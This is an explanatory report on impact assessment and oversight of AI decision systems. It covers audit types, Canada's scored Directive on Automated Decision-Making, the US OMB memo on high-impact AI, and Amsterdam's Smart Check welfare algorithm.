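# Impact assessment and oversight of AI systems: who does it, at what stage, and with what resources

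## The kinds of impact assessment and the people who carry them out

An impact assessment of an AI system is a structured study of whom the system may affect and how, done to inform a decision about building or using it. When the system makes or supports decisions, the study is usually called an algorithmic impact assessment (AIA). Governments, companies, hired auditors, academics and journalists all do some of this work, partly before a system goes into use and partly after. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of the field, treats impact assessment as one of four instruments of accountability, along with documentation, audit and redress.

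Suppose a city wants software to select benefit claims for investigation. The software scores each claim based on past investigations, and a high score leads to a new investigation. Before the city buys the software, somebody should ask whether it is needed, which personal data it will use, and whether the past investigations were biased. Before launch, somebody should test whether high scores point to wrong claims and whether some groups get them more often than others. Once the system is running, somebody should monitor what investigators do with the scores and what happens to people who are wrongly suspected. *Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira et al., 2024) cites a real example, a welfare fraud system in Rotterdam that was biased against immigrants and frequently labelled them as fraudsters.

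The city, the vendor, a data protection authority, an outside auditor and the claimants could each do part of this checking. The rules in force around the world differ mainly in which of them must do it, when, and what happens if they find a problem.

### From environmental statements to algorithmic ones

AI impact assessments are modelled on those in environmental law. The US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 requires federal agencies to study how a proposed action would affect the human environment and report the results in an environmental impact statement. The law professor Andrew Selbst notes in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021) that private companies do these studies too, because the Act covers any project that needs federal money or a federal permit.

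*Assembling Accountability* (2021), a Data & Society comparison of assessment practices by Emanuel Moss, Jacob Metcalf and colleagues, describes an environmental impact assessment in Wyoming. In 2014 Anadarko Petroleum wanted to drill dozens of gas wells across 1,840 acres of federal land there. It hired Big Horn Environmental Consultants, whose fieldworkers recorded air, soil and water conditions, threatened species and archaeological remains. The consultants graded the likely damage by severity and compared Anadarko's plan with a smaller one and with no drilling. The Bureau of Land Management, which had to decide on the permit, published the impact statement, took public comments, and then approved the drilling.

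It could have done so even if the statement had described severe damage. In 1980 the Supreme Court interpreted the Act as a rule about procedure. An agency must study the damage, but judges will not overturn its choice for giving the damage too little weight. Selbst argues that this interpretation settled how American lawyers think about impact assessments in general.

Privacy law then adopted the impact assessment. US federal agencies write and publish privacy impact assessments when they launch or change a system that handles personal information. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a data protection impact assessment from any organisation, public or private, whose use of personal data is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights.

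In April 2018 the AI Now Institute, a research institute in New York, adapted these models to software that public agencies use to make decisions. Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, objected that the European assessments are not made public and give outside researchers no access. Under their scheme, an agency first publishes its definition of an "automated decision system", which should cover a program that rates teachers but not the spell-checker on an official's computer. The agency then discloses each system it has or wants, assesses it for inaccuracy, bias and harm to particular communities, and plans how outside researchers will get access. All of this happens before the agency commits to buying a system. The public can comment, and anyone who finds the assessment deficient can go to an oversight body or to court. Researchers get access soon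 after launch, for example within six months, and the agency repeats the whole process regularly, perhaps every two years.

Two cases explain some of the design. The data analysis company Palantir gave its platform to the New Orleans police for free, so the deal bypassed ordinary purchasing and the city council was largely unaware of it. This is why the rule requires an agency to assess a system regardless of how it was acquired. In Corpus Christi, Texas, an environmental assessment of a highway did not identify that the road would further segregate a historically Black neighbourhood, and residents won a multi-million-dollar settlement. Reisman and colleagues concluded that assessors tend to see the effects on people like themselves, and that the public comment period has to bring out the effects on others.

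The weak point was funding. They warned that outside auditing could become an "unfunded tax on researchers", while internal auditors might come to favour the interests of their employers. They suggested an independent government-wide office, similar to an inspector general, and a fund to pay outside auditors, but gave no figure for either.

### Seven kinds of assessment

The word "assessment" now covers exercises that have little in common, and people often confuse them with audits and evaluations. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) compiles the legal duties behind four of the seven kinds below: the questionnaire, the data protection assessment, the conformity assessment and the bias audit.

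| Kind | Question | Who does it | When | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scored questionnaire (Canada's federal government) | How serious could this system's effects be, on a fixed scale? | The department that will use the system | Before the system goes live, then on a schedule and after changes | An impact level, which determines the department's further duties |
| Data protection impact assessment | What risks does this use of personal data create for people's rights? | The organisation in charge of the data | Before high-risk processing, and when the risk changes | An internal document on risks and countermeasures |
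| Human or fundamental rights assessment | Whose rights could suffer, and how? | A firm the company hires, or the organisation using the system | Company studies mostly after the event; the EU's version before first use | A report, with measures to limit the harm |
| Conformity assessment | Does the product meet the legal requirements? | The provider, or an accredited outside body | Before sale, and after substantial changes | A declaration that opens the market to the product |
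| Bias audit | Do results differ by sex, race or another protected trait? | An auditor the company hires, or researchers and journalists | Before first use and yearly under New York City's law; otherwise mostly during use | Figures by group, sometimes public |
| Model evaluation | What can this AI model do, and what does it tend to do? | The developer, a government institute or a specialist firm | Mostly between training and release | Test results |
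| Company risk report | How likely are the company's models to cause grave harm, given its safeguards? | The developer, sometimes with outside reviewers | At times the company or a law sets | A written argument about the level of risk |

None of these would serve the city on its own. A data protection assessment would examine whether the city may link tax records to benefit claims, but could miss that the software flags one ethnic group twice as often as another. A bias audit would catch that, but wouldn't address whether scoring poor people for suspicion is a good idea at all. The Data & Society researchers call this the specification dilemma: a system can do harm both by failing to work as its designers intended and by working exactly as intended. In their example of facial recognition, a false match can put an innocent person in jail, but even a system that never errs could frighten people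 away from a demonstration, a harm that accuracy figures don't capture.

They also separate an impact from a harm. In a hiring program, the impact is a difference in error rates between men and women, and the harm is that a woman unfairly loses the job. Assessors work with impacts because they can measure them, so their measurements can keep improving while reflecting less of the harm people suffer.

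The laws require less than AI Now wanted. *Assessing the Assessments* (2023), a chart by the US privacy advocacy group EPIC, compares 18 laws, orders and proposals. Only two called for third-party testing, and both were bills: the federal Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022 and a proposal in Washington State. Of the measures already in force, only Canada's directive clearly required the assessor to publish the result.

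Organisations can use at least two general templates for impact assessment. Both are voluntary, so each organisation decides how rigorously to apply them. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has a method called HUDERIA for judging an AI system's risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its AI committee adopted the method in November 2024 as non-binding guidance for public bodies and companies, as Digital Policy Alert recorded. The edition that the Council of Europe (2026) published in April 2026 combines the general method with a set of working materials called COBRA. An assessor first uses COBRA to collect information on a system's context, design and deployment and to map its possible risks. The method then leads to a plan for reducing or removing those risks. The other template is ISO/IEC 42005, a 2025 standard from the international standards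 bodies ISO and IEC that gives guidance on how an organisation should carry out and document an impact assessment of an AI system.

### The stages of a system's life

A different set of people can check an AI system at each stage of its life: design, training, testing, release, use and retirement.

During design, hardly anyone outside the developer knows the system exists, so the developer's own staff do the checking, along with the agency that writes the specification if the system is a public purchase. Changes are easiest to make at this stage. Selbst's article describes "pause points" in development, when a regulator could reasonably ask a firm for information. Training is even more closed to outsiders. The developer chooses the data and the objective, and usually only its own engineers and safety staff can see what is happening. During testing, contractors, specialist evaluators and,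 in a few countries, government institutes start to take part.

At release, an accredited body may check conformity, a purchasing office can refuse to sign the contract, and a regulator may be able to keep a product off the market. After release, more people and organisations can oversee the system, but they tend to have less leverage, since by then the city has paid for its software and reorganised its investigators around it. The organisation that uses the system can monitor it. Data protection authorities can investigate, market surveillance authorities (the national bodies that check products on the EU market) can order corrections or withdrawal, and researchers, journalists and courts can take up complaints. Very large online platforms in the EU must have an independent audit every year.

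Retirement gets the least attention. None of the duties that Cen and Alur compare takes effect when an organisation switches a system off or when it should do so. In New Orleans, the mayor's office let the police department's Palantir contract expire only after press reports about the department's use of the system. AI Now's two-year renewal would at least set a regular time to consider whether a system should be retired.

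An assessment can come too early, before anyone has settled the features that matter, or too late to help the people already harmed. In the older fields, the most common arrangement is a single study before the project begins. The Data & Society researchers consider this a separate failure when nobody later compares the forecast with the outcome, since a project's effects may look quite different once it is running.

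### First-, second- and third-party review

Hartmann and colleagues divide audits into three kinds according to who carries them out. In a first-party audit, an organisation examines its own system. In a second-party audit, a contractor examines it for a fee. A third-party audit comes from someone with no contract with the developer, such as a regulator, a university group, a newspaper or an association of the people affected. Second-party audits carry a conflict of interest, because a consultancy that wants the next contract has a reason to be lenient, and the client can then show the public a clean audit. Hartmann and colleagues call this "audit washing".

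A review's label is a poor guide to whether it is second-party or third-party. New York City's law on hiring software requires an independent auditor, but the employer or vendor pays for the audit. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) discusses who might check whether developers of the most capable AI models follow their own safety policies, with candidates ranging from the Big Four accounting firms to specialist evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research. If the developer chooses and pays the reviewer, this is also second-party review under Hartmann's definition, even though the paper calls it third-party.

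Real third parties are independent but can see very little of the systems they assess. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025), which describes a bias audit at the Dutch student finance agency DUO, mentions restricted access to data as a frequent obstacle, along with disagreement over who counts as a legitimate auditor and uncertainty about which measure of fairness fits the case.

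People disagree about how much access an auditor needs. Cen and Alur argue that every auditor should get at least black-box access, meaning the ability to enter cases of their choice and observe the outputs. This access doesn't expose trade secrets, works with any underlying technology, costs little to repeat, and is possible before launch. They treat the audit as a statistical test. Suppose the law presumes that the city's software flags men and women at the same rate. That presumption is the null hypothesis, and the auditor must disprove it by finding a difference too large to attribute to chance. The cut-off the auditor sets determines how often a fair system will wrongly fail. A legislature could also reverse the presumption, and then the vendor would have to prove that the software is fair. Once these choices are specified, the auditor can calculate how much evidence, and therefore how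 much access, the audit requires.

Hartmann and colleagues hold that black-box access is not enough, and that researchers and civil society also need the model and its training data. This is close to the view of Cen and Alur, who call black-box access a minimum and accept that it cannot reveal what developers intended or whether they followed good practice. Queries could establish that the benefits software flags immigrants more often, but researchers would probably need the training data to find out that past investigators had targeted immigrants.

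### A body that receives the assessment

If nobody else reads an assessment, it changes only what the people who wrote it were already willing to change. The Data & Society researchers build on the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain to the forum what it did and why. The forum may question and judge that explanation, and the actor may face consequences if the judgement is unfavourable. In Wyoming, Anadarko was the actor and the Bureau of Land Management was the forum. The Bureau could question the plans, ask for changes, and delay or refuse the permit.

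Many schemes have an actor but no separate forum. When Nike commissioned a human rights assessment after allegations of child labour in its supply chain, only Nike could decide which findings to act on. The researchers describe such cases as a collapse of actor and forum into one. In their view, a company's voluntary promise to audit itself may do some good but is not accountability. The same failure would occur if the city's IT department assessed the benefits software and kept the result to itself. A second failure is the "toothless forum", which is separate from the actor but cannot compel anything. An ethics panel that received the department's assessment but could only advise would be one.

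Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2022), in *A relationship and not a thing*, later decided that oversight needs more than a regulator and the firms it regulates. A regulator that deals only with those firms gradually comes to share their view of what is reasonable. So the public needs a way to challenge the regulator as well, as American environmental groups do when they sue over an inadequate impact statement. This route is harder to use for algorithms. Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested after a false facial recognition match, could sue for a change of policy because he had been injured himself. Someone who only belongs to a group that the system misidentifies more often would struggle to get a hearing in a US court.

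Selbst's doubts begin earlier, with the firms that write the assessments. In Selbst's view, a duty to assess has two aims. It should make builders think about harm while they can still change the design, and it should leave a record of their choices and reasons from which regulators and the public can learn. Firms can frustrate the first aim fairly easily. Only they know the system well enough to assess it, so the rules must leave them discretion, which they will use to serve their own priorities, chiefly profit and avoiding liability.

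His main evidence is the sociologist Lauren Edelman's work on American employers. Anti-discrimination law was vague about what employers had to do, so they created diversity officers and training courses, and managers learned to talk about litigation risk instead of fairness. Judges came to accept the offices and courses as proof of compliance, even where the workplace was no more equal than before. Selbst also cites a more hopeful argument by Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan that companies took privacy more seriously once it became part of ordinary business risk. These are inferences from neighbouring fields, but most AIA proposals share the conditions Edelman describes, with vague duties that firms interpret for themselves.

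Selbst still supports a duty to assess impacts, but he wants legislators to require some minimum results as well as the paperwork. He expects the documentation to justify the effort, since it can be useful even without full compliance. He may be too optimistic, because Metcalf and colleagues point out that a company can be liable for dangers it knew about, which gives it a reason not to look for them or not to record them. Selbst also concedes that reformers may get only one chance to pass a law and could spend it on a weak assessment duty.

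### Oversight needed and oversight achieved

Oversight capacity, in the broad sense, is the staff, money, expertise, access and legal powers available for oversight. A forum with every legal power can still have too few people to read what it receives. The Data & Society researchers list missing administrative capacity among the ways an assessment regime fails, because a legal duty without staff and money behind it has no more force than a recommendation.

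Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, give the idea a more exact form. Their subject is the use of AI to do AI research inside companies, but the terms carry over. Someone has oversight of a process to the extent that they understand it and exercise informed control over it. The oversight gap is a difference:

oversight gap = oversight needed − oversight achieved

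An organisation's capacity limits how much oversight it can achieve, but it may well achieve less, through negligence or to save money. Suppose a city runs 40 automated systems that each need a yearly review. Its reviewers have time for 15, but they finish only 10 because their managers keep moving them to other work. That leaves 30 systems unreviewed. Hiring more reviewers would increase the city's capacity, but it would not reduce the number of unreviewed systems if the new reviewers were also moved to other work.

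Using AI systems in AI research can change both the need for oversight and the capacity to provide it. Chan and colleagues expect that these systems could add to capacity, because they leave detailed logs and a company can monitor them around the clock, which no human employee would accept. But the systems also produce more code and experiments to check, and researchers who no longer do the work by hand may lose the knowledge they need to spot mistakes. The paper therefore proposes that companies track, among other things, how researchers spend their time, how often AI makes high-stakes decisions, and which errors got past review.

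Chan and colleagues consider only whether the need for oversight is rising or falling. They do not try to determine how much is enough, because oversight costs money and can slow research, and people disagree about how much of either is worth accepting.

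## Canada: government departments score their own systems

Since April 2020, Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has required federal departments to score the likely impact of any new system that makes or supports decisions about people, and to publish the result before using the system. According to the Government of Canada's official timeline, *Progress on AI in government*, the directive was launched in March 2019, which gave departments about a year to prepare. The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee that oversees how the government is run, issues the directive. Its administrative arm, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, maintains the questionnaire that produces the score. In Canada, "AIA" refers to this questionnaire.

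### Which systems need a score

The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sets five conditions for the directive to apply. A federal department must use the system, and must have developed or bought it after 1 April 2020 or significantly changed it since. The system must play some part in an administrative decision, meaning one that can affect a person's legal rights, privileges or interests. It must also replace or assist human judgement, and it must affect real people, so the directive covers pilots but not laboratory tests.

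The scope includes simple rule-based programs as well as machine learning, and a system can qualify even if an officer makes the final decision. For example, a program that only summarises a file for the officer who decides on eligibility needs an assessment, but a program that applies an age limit written into the regulations doesn't, because applying it requires no judgement. The benefits software in the earlier example would qualify if a federal department ran it, because its scores feed into decisions to investigate people.

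The directive applies to about 97 institutions but excludes some large users of personal data. The Canada Revenue Agency, which collects taxes, is exempt under its own statute. National security systems are also exempt, although the guide encourages departments to follow as many of the rules as they safely can. A system from before April 2020 stays exempt as long as the department makes only minor changes, such as security patches or retraining that doesn't much affect how the model works. A department that cannot meet a requirement may ask the Enterprise Architecture Review Board, an internal government board, for an exception.

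### Filling in the questionnaire

The official responsible is normally the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme that will use the system. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's current guidance, *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (May 2026), recommends a team that knows the service, the data and the software. The team must consult the department's lawyers before it develops or buys anything, and should involve the privacy office and specialists in diversity and inclusion.

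The team should complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase, to identify which safeguards the department will need to build, and again just before launch, to check that the answers still describe the system as built. The department publishes the second version on the government's open data portal in English and French. It must then review the assessment on a schedule it chooses, and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

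The answers to 65 questions about risk add up to a raw impact score of at most 169 points. The 16 questions about data are worth the most, up to 55 points, followed by 20 questions about the impact on people and the environment, worth up to 52. Questions about the project can add up to 22 points, those about the system 17 and those about the algorithm 15. A single question about the type of decision can add up to 8.

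Another 41 questions cover mitigation and are worth up to 77 points. Four of them concern consultation and are worth a total of 10 points. The remaining 67 points are for data quality, procedural fairness and privacy measures, such as keeping an audit trail or giving people a way to challenge a decision.

The two totals combine as follows:

- If the mitigation score is below 80% of its maximum, the current score equals the raw impact score.
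- If the mitigation score is 80% or more of its maximum, the current score is the raw impact score minus 15%.

The current score, as a percentage of 169, determines the level. Level I runs up to 25%, Level II from 26% to 50%, Level III from 51% to 75%, and Level IV from 76% up.

The weights make a system's level depend about as much on the kind of data a department uses as on how its decisions affect people. A system with the maximum score for impact and no points in any other category would reach 31%, which is only Level II. A system with no points for data could not reach Level IV, because the other five categories add up to 114 points, or 67%. No real system would have answers that extreme.

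### How mitigation can lower the level

Suppose a department wants software that recommends which benefit claims to refuse, and the software scores 90 out of 169 points on the risk questions. That is 53%, which puts it at Level III. The department then needs at least 62 out of 77 points on the mitigation questions to reach the 80% threshold for the discount.

If the department scores 61 points for mitigation, it gets no discount and the system stays at Level III. A score of 62 lowers the current score to 76.5, or 45% of the maximum, which moves the system down to Level II.

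The extra point matters because the rules for Level III are stricter than those for Level II. Under the 2023 text of the directive, a Level III system may not make the final decision, and the head of the department must approve its use. A Level II system may refuse claims without direct human involvement, and the directive doesn't require the department head's approval. The discount moves systems with raw scores from about 86 to 99 from Level III to Level II. It can also move systems with about 129 to 149 points from Level IV to Level III, and those with 44 to 49 from Level II to Level I, but it never moves a system by more than one level.

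A discount is defensible because it gives a department a motive to plan safeguards early, and 15% is a modest reward for answering most of the mitigation questions well. The department also can't lower a system's level just by putting in place the safeguards that the directive requires at that level, because only a new assessment can change it.

But the discount is generous in two ways. A department that consulted nobody, and so got no points for consultation, could still qualify by earning all 67 other points. And the points come from the department's own answers, which no outsider has to verify before the level takes effect. Under the guidance, departments only have to keep documentary evidence ready in case someone asks for it.

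The rule for unknown answers has a similar weakness. Under the guidance, a team that doesn't know the answer to a question should select the option with the lowest score. On a risk question, this treats an unknown risk as no risk, so a department whose vendor disclosed little about its software could get a lower raw score than one that knew of problems in its data. On a mitigation question, the lowest score counts against the department, which seems safer.

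### What each level requires

The table lists the main duties that vary by level, taken from the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The government amended the directive in June 2025, so details may differ in the current version.

| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice to the people affected | None | Plain-language notice wherever the service is offered | The same, plus published documentation on how the system works | As Level III |
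| Peer review | None | At least one outside expert, or a description of the system in a peer-reviewed journal | As Level II | At least two experts, or a journal article |
| Human involvement | The system may decide alone | The system may decide alone | A human makes the final decision | A human makes the final decision |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Recurring courses, with proof of completion |
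| Approval before use | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board |

The duty to explain decisions also grows with the system's level. For a Level I system, a department publishes a general explanation of common results. At higher levels, it gives each person who is refused a benefit or service an individual explanation in plain language.

Some duties apply at every level. The department must test its data and model for unintended bias before launch, monitor the results afterwards, and tell people how they can challenge a decision. If it uses a vendor's proprietary software, the government must keep the right to test it and to let outside auditors examine it. This clause could give a federal auditor much deeper access than the inputs and outputs that Cen and Alur treat as the minimum, but only if someone orders an audit.

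No score leads to a ban. A system that scored 95% would need the Treasury Board's approval, but the directive doesn't require the Board to refuse it.

The peer review is the nearest thing to an outside check, but the department chooses the expert, who may work for another government institution or be a paid contractor. Hartmann and colleagues would call a contractor's review a second-party review. The 2023 text requires the expert to review the system, but doesn't mention the questionnaire or its score. A Level I system needs no peer review, so if a department underestimates a system's risks badly enough to score it at Level I, no expert has to review it.

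### What departments have published

One published assessment covers a machine-learning tool that helps sort the workload of employment insurance claims. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for the tool gives a raw impact score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29. The current score is also 30, so the department's mitigation measures did not lower the score, but the system was already at Level I. At that level, according to the results page, the department does not have to arrange peer review, notify claimants or analyze effects by gender and other characteristics.

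That could be a sensible outcome, since the tool sorts work and officers remain involved in recalculating claims. But the order in which a government handles claims determines who waits for money, and a claimant would learn of the tool's role only by finding the assessment on the portal. An outside reader can't tell from a score of 30 whether the department considered how delays affect people with no other income. The written answers are more useful for that, and they are probably the best reason to publish the whole questionnaire.

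The government has a second public record, the AI Register, whose first version came out in November 2025. It lists more than 400 systems from 42 institutions, according to *Directive* (Mabkhout, 2026), an entry in a legal dictionary project at the University of Montreal. That figure can't be used as the number of systems that should have an assessment, because the register includes projects that departments are still studying and AI that plays no part in administrative decisions, and the directive also applies to software that isn't AI. The government compiled the first version from existing records, including published assessments, parliamentary answers and access to information requests, so a system that a department never reported anywhere would be missing from it. This limits the register's use for finding systems that should have an assessment but lack one.

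The Secretariat's Responsible Data and AI team advises departments on the directive and helps them complete their assessments. Neither the directive nor the guidance on the questionnaire sets staffing levels or budgets for the Secretariat or the departments. Each department has to make time for its own programme managers, lawyers, privacy officers and data specialists to do the work.

### Four reviews of the directive

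The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat has to review the directive every two years, and its *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) summarises the first three. The first, in 2020–21, clarified the requirements and strengthened those on transparency and quality. The second produced guidelines. The third, in 2022–23, widened the scope, and the amendments of April 2023 added measures on bias testing, peer review and explanations. Departments also had to start giving their reasons for automating a decision and considering the effects on people with disabilities.

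The questionnaire has also grown, from 51 questions on risk and 34 on mitigation in autumn 2024 to 65 and 41 today. The World Privacy Forum (2024), a research group that studies privacy and data governance, reported that the team in charge of the questionnaire calls it a work in progress.

For the fourth review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat held five consultation sessions in December 2024 and ran a survey that drew more than 60 responses. Its summary, *Quatrième examen de la Directive sur la prise de décision automatisée* (2025), lists comments from 50 institutions, including 29 federal institutions, 8 from civil society and 2 universities. Although more than half of the institutions were federal, some of the strongest demands in the summary were for more supervision of departments.

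The June 2025 amendments were meant to improve transparency, testing and the accountability of senior officials. The questionnaire now has more space for written explanations, which respondents had requested because yes-or-no answers can leave out a lot. It also has more detailed questions about the system, the algorithm and its effects. Departments now have to approve their assessments as well as review and update them.

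The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed a public notice even for Level I systems, and approval by an assistant deputy minister for Level I and Level II systems. Peer reviewers would have had to examine the questionnaire as well as the system. A department could no longer have used a journal article in place of the expert, because the Secretariat doubted that a journal's reviewers would consider the ethical questions. These changes were proposed for consultation, and the government rejected some of the other proposals.

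### Criticisms and the government's replies

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* discusses when departments should release their assessments. A department is supposed to start the questionnaire at the design stage but only has to publish the final version before launch. By then it has paid for the software and trained its staff. AI Now's original scheme would have let the public comment before the agency committed to buying a system. In the fourth review, respondents again asked for early consultation with the people affected. The Secretariat added questions on consultation to the AIA but put off deciding whether to make consultation compulsory. The new questions could prompt a department to consult, but it can still get the discount if it doesn't.

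The Secretariat proposed extending the directive to agents of Parliament, such as the Auditor General and the Privacy Commissioner, who are exempt. Most respondents agreed, but some argued that the exemption protects these offices' independence and confidentiality. The government kept the exemption and promised clearer wording. Extending the directive to all organisations and to a wider range of tools is listed for later consideration.

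The Secretariat also intends to evaluate the scoring at some point, along with the cumulative effects of several automated systems on the same person. A questionnaire that covers one system at a time can't easily capture these effects. For example, someone who applies for a visa, a work permit and a benefit might encounter three systems, each with a low impact level.

The hardest disagreement is over enforcement. The Secretariat had proposed that a senior official in each department sign a summary confirming that a system complied with the directive, and send it to the Secretariat before launch. The Secretariat would then have published a yearly overview. Respondents agreed that accountability needed strengthening, but some objected that a published overview wouldn't improve compliance. The government dropped both ideas and promised guidance on reporting instead. That objection is a weak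 reason to drop the signed summaries, which would have given the Secretariat a list of systems to check even without a published overview.

It is also unclear who is responsible for checking compliance. Under the current guidance, the office of the government's Chief Information Officer, which is part of the Secretariat, oversees compliance. The 2025 consultation summary says the Chief Information Officer has no power to monitor compliance and leaves the job to the head of each department. Perhaps "overseeing" just means giving advice. If so, the person who checks whether a department followed the rules also runs that department, and may want the system most. Some respondents asked for an independent regulator or oversight body. The government made no change and left the matter for a broader update of its policies.

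Under the 2023 text of the directive, the Treasury Board can take any measure that the Financial Administration Act allows against an institution that doesn't comply. Mabkhout explains that a directive in Canadian law is usually an internal rule for officials. Breaking it can lead to administrative sanctions, but the directive generally gives outsiders no rights. A claimant who is refused a benefit can ask a court to overturn the refusal as unreasonable or discriminatory, but she probably couldn't win just by showing that the department never completed its questionnaire.

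I would not conclude from this that departments ignore the directive.

The published assessments show that at least some departments follow the requirement, and senior officials have a reason to take care over public documents that carry their names. But the system depends on departments to report themselves.

### Do the forms change how people think?

Supporters of assessment forms also hope that answering the questions makes a team think differently about its system. Nari Johnson and Hoda Heidari tested this in *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023), a classroom study with 38 students in a university course on AI's effects on society. The students took on roles such as machine-learning scientist or product manager. Each team completed one of three existing assessment templates for one of two imaginary generative AI systems, and students answered questionnaires before and after the exercise.

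Johnson and Heidari found preliminary evidence that the exercise changed how students saw the risks of these systems and how much responsibility they thought AI experts had for dealing with harm. The students also found faults that several of the templates shared, raised concerns about format and content, and questioned whether such an exercise could foresee and prevent harm. The study is small, and its participants had chosen a course on AI ethics. They also faced no launch deadline or pressure from a manager to produce a low score, so the effect on a government project team could well be weaker.

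### The United States: impact assessments without a score

US federal agencies also assess their own systems, but they don't calculate an impact level. In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget replaced its March 2024 memo, M-24-10, with M-25-21. The old memo had separate categories for AI affecting people's rights and AI affecting their safety. The new one has a single category, "high-impact" AI, for systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. This is narrower than the Canadian scope, which includes systems that give an officer only one piece of information among many.

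The same minimum practices apply to all high-impact systems. The agency must test the system before use, complete an impact assessment, monitor the results, train the staff who operate it, and provide human oversight and a way to appeal. The impact assessment covers the system's purpose and expected benefits, the quality of its data, its costs, and its possible effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who didn't work on the system has to review it. The review is still internal, but unlike Canada's peer review, it doesn't depend on the score the project team gave its own system.

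Each agency has a Chief AI Officer, who can waive a minimum practice for a particular system if following it would increase the overall risk or seriously obstruct critical work. The officer must report waivers to OMB, and the agency must publish a summary of them. The officer is also responsible for promoting the use of AI in the agency, which is awkward to combine with deciding on waivers.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that their high-impact systems followed the minimum practices, and under the memo they must stop using any that don't. They report to OMB through yearly inventories and on request, but they don't have to publish the assessments, so outsiders have less to read than in Canada. The December 2024 inventories, made under the older memo, give an idea of the workload. Agencies listed more than 1,700 uses of AI and classified 227 as affecting rights or safety. OMB had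 already given agencies extra time for many of these, so April 2026 was a second deadline for those that stayed in use and met the new definition.

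## Amsterdam: a welfare algorithm that was assessed thoroughly and then abandoned

Between 2019 and 2023, the city of Amsterdam developed Smart Check (Slimme Check in Dutch), an algorithm for selecting welfare applications to investigate. It resembled the benefits software in the earlier example, but the city built it in-house. In some ways Amsterdam went further than Canada's directive requires. It consulted welfare recipients, tested both the software and its caseworkers for bias, and gave journalists the code. It then tried the system on real applicants and dropped it because of the results.

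Most of the public evidence comes from a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, the nonprofit newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Their main article, which the Pulitzer Center republished as *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), follows the people involved. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains how the reporters tested the model.

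### What the city wanted

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker checks the application and can pass it to the investigations department. Investigators can request bank records, summon the applicant to city hall and sometimes visit the home unannounced, and the applicant may have to wait for the money in the meantime. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, told reporters that more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. Smart Check was supposed to take over the caseworker's first check. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of those cases. It projected that the model would spare up to 125 residents from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

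The project followed a national scandal. In 2019 it emerged that the Dutch government had been using an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits. Over six years, the authorities had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. Families fell into debt, and the government resigned in 2021. Amsterdam also had an older tool of its own, the Fraud Scorecard, which counted education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors.

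### How Smart Check scored an application

The model used 15 inputs, including earlier welfare benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out gender and nationality, and tried to avoid inputs such as postcodes that can stand in for ethnicity. They chose an "explainable boosting machine", which adds up a separate contribution from each input, so staff can see what raised a score. The model labelled any application scoring above 0.56 "investigation-worthy".

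The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations. Sennay Ghebreab, an AI researcher at the University of Amsterdam whom the city consulted, warned that it could pick up the caseworkers' old biases. The data were also unrepresentative. More than half of the past cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", while caseworkers normally flagged only around 7% of people, according to Lighthouse Reports. The city admitted that the labels were partly subjective.

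### The assessments and the people who approved them

The Netherlands has a public Algorithm Register, in which government bodies describe algorithms they use or are developing. The entry for Smart Check, titled *Researchworthiness*, lists a data protection impact assessment, a human rights assessment called the IAMA, a general AI impact assessment, a security scan and an ethics guide.

Researchers at Utrecht University wrote the IAMA for the Dutch interior ministry in 2021, before the EU had settled on its FRIA. Project teams use it to work through questions about why the government wants an algorithm, what data and rules go into it, how officials will use the output, and which fundamental rights it could affect. The register entry links to Smart Check's data protection assessment but not to its IAMA, so readers of the register can't see how the city answered the question about why it wanted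 an algorithm.

The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. In the terms used earlier, the officer's review was first-party and Deloitte's was second-party.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate and researcher who had advised the city informally for almost two years, disagreed with them because he thought the problems were too basic for any technical correction. He argued that a model adjusted to be fair to migrants in general could still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes, and that testers would struggle to find such biases. He also doubted that a government is entitled to judge what citizens will do from data about what other people did.

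### The clients' council objects

The Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 welfare recipients and representatives of interest groups, opposed the project from the start. City staff presented Smart Check to the council in late 2021, explaining the inputs, the bias analysis and the effect on caseworkers' routines. The council was still opposed after two more meetings, and in March 2022 it advised the city to stop.

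The council first objected to particular inputs. The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, reports that the council considered it discriminatory to use someone's year of birth as a sign of possible fraud. The developers accepted this, removed age and other potentially discriminatory inputs, and reduced the total number of inputs.

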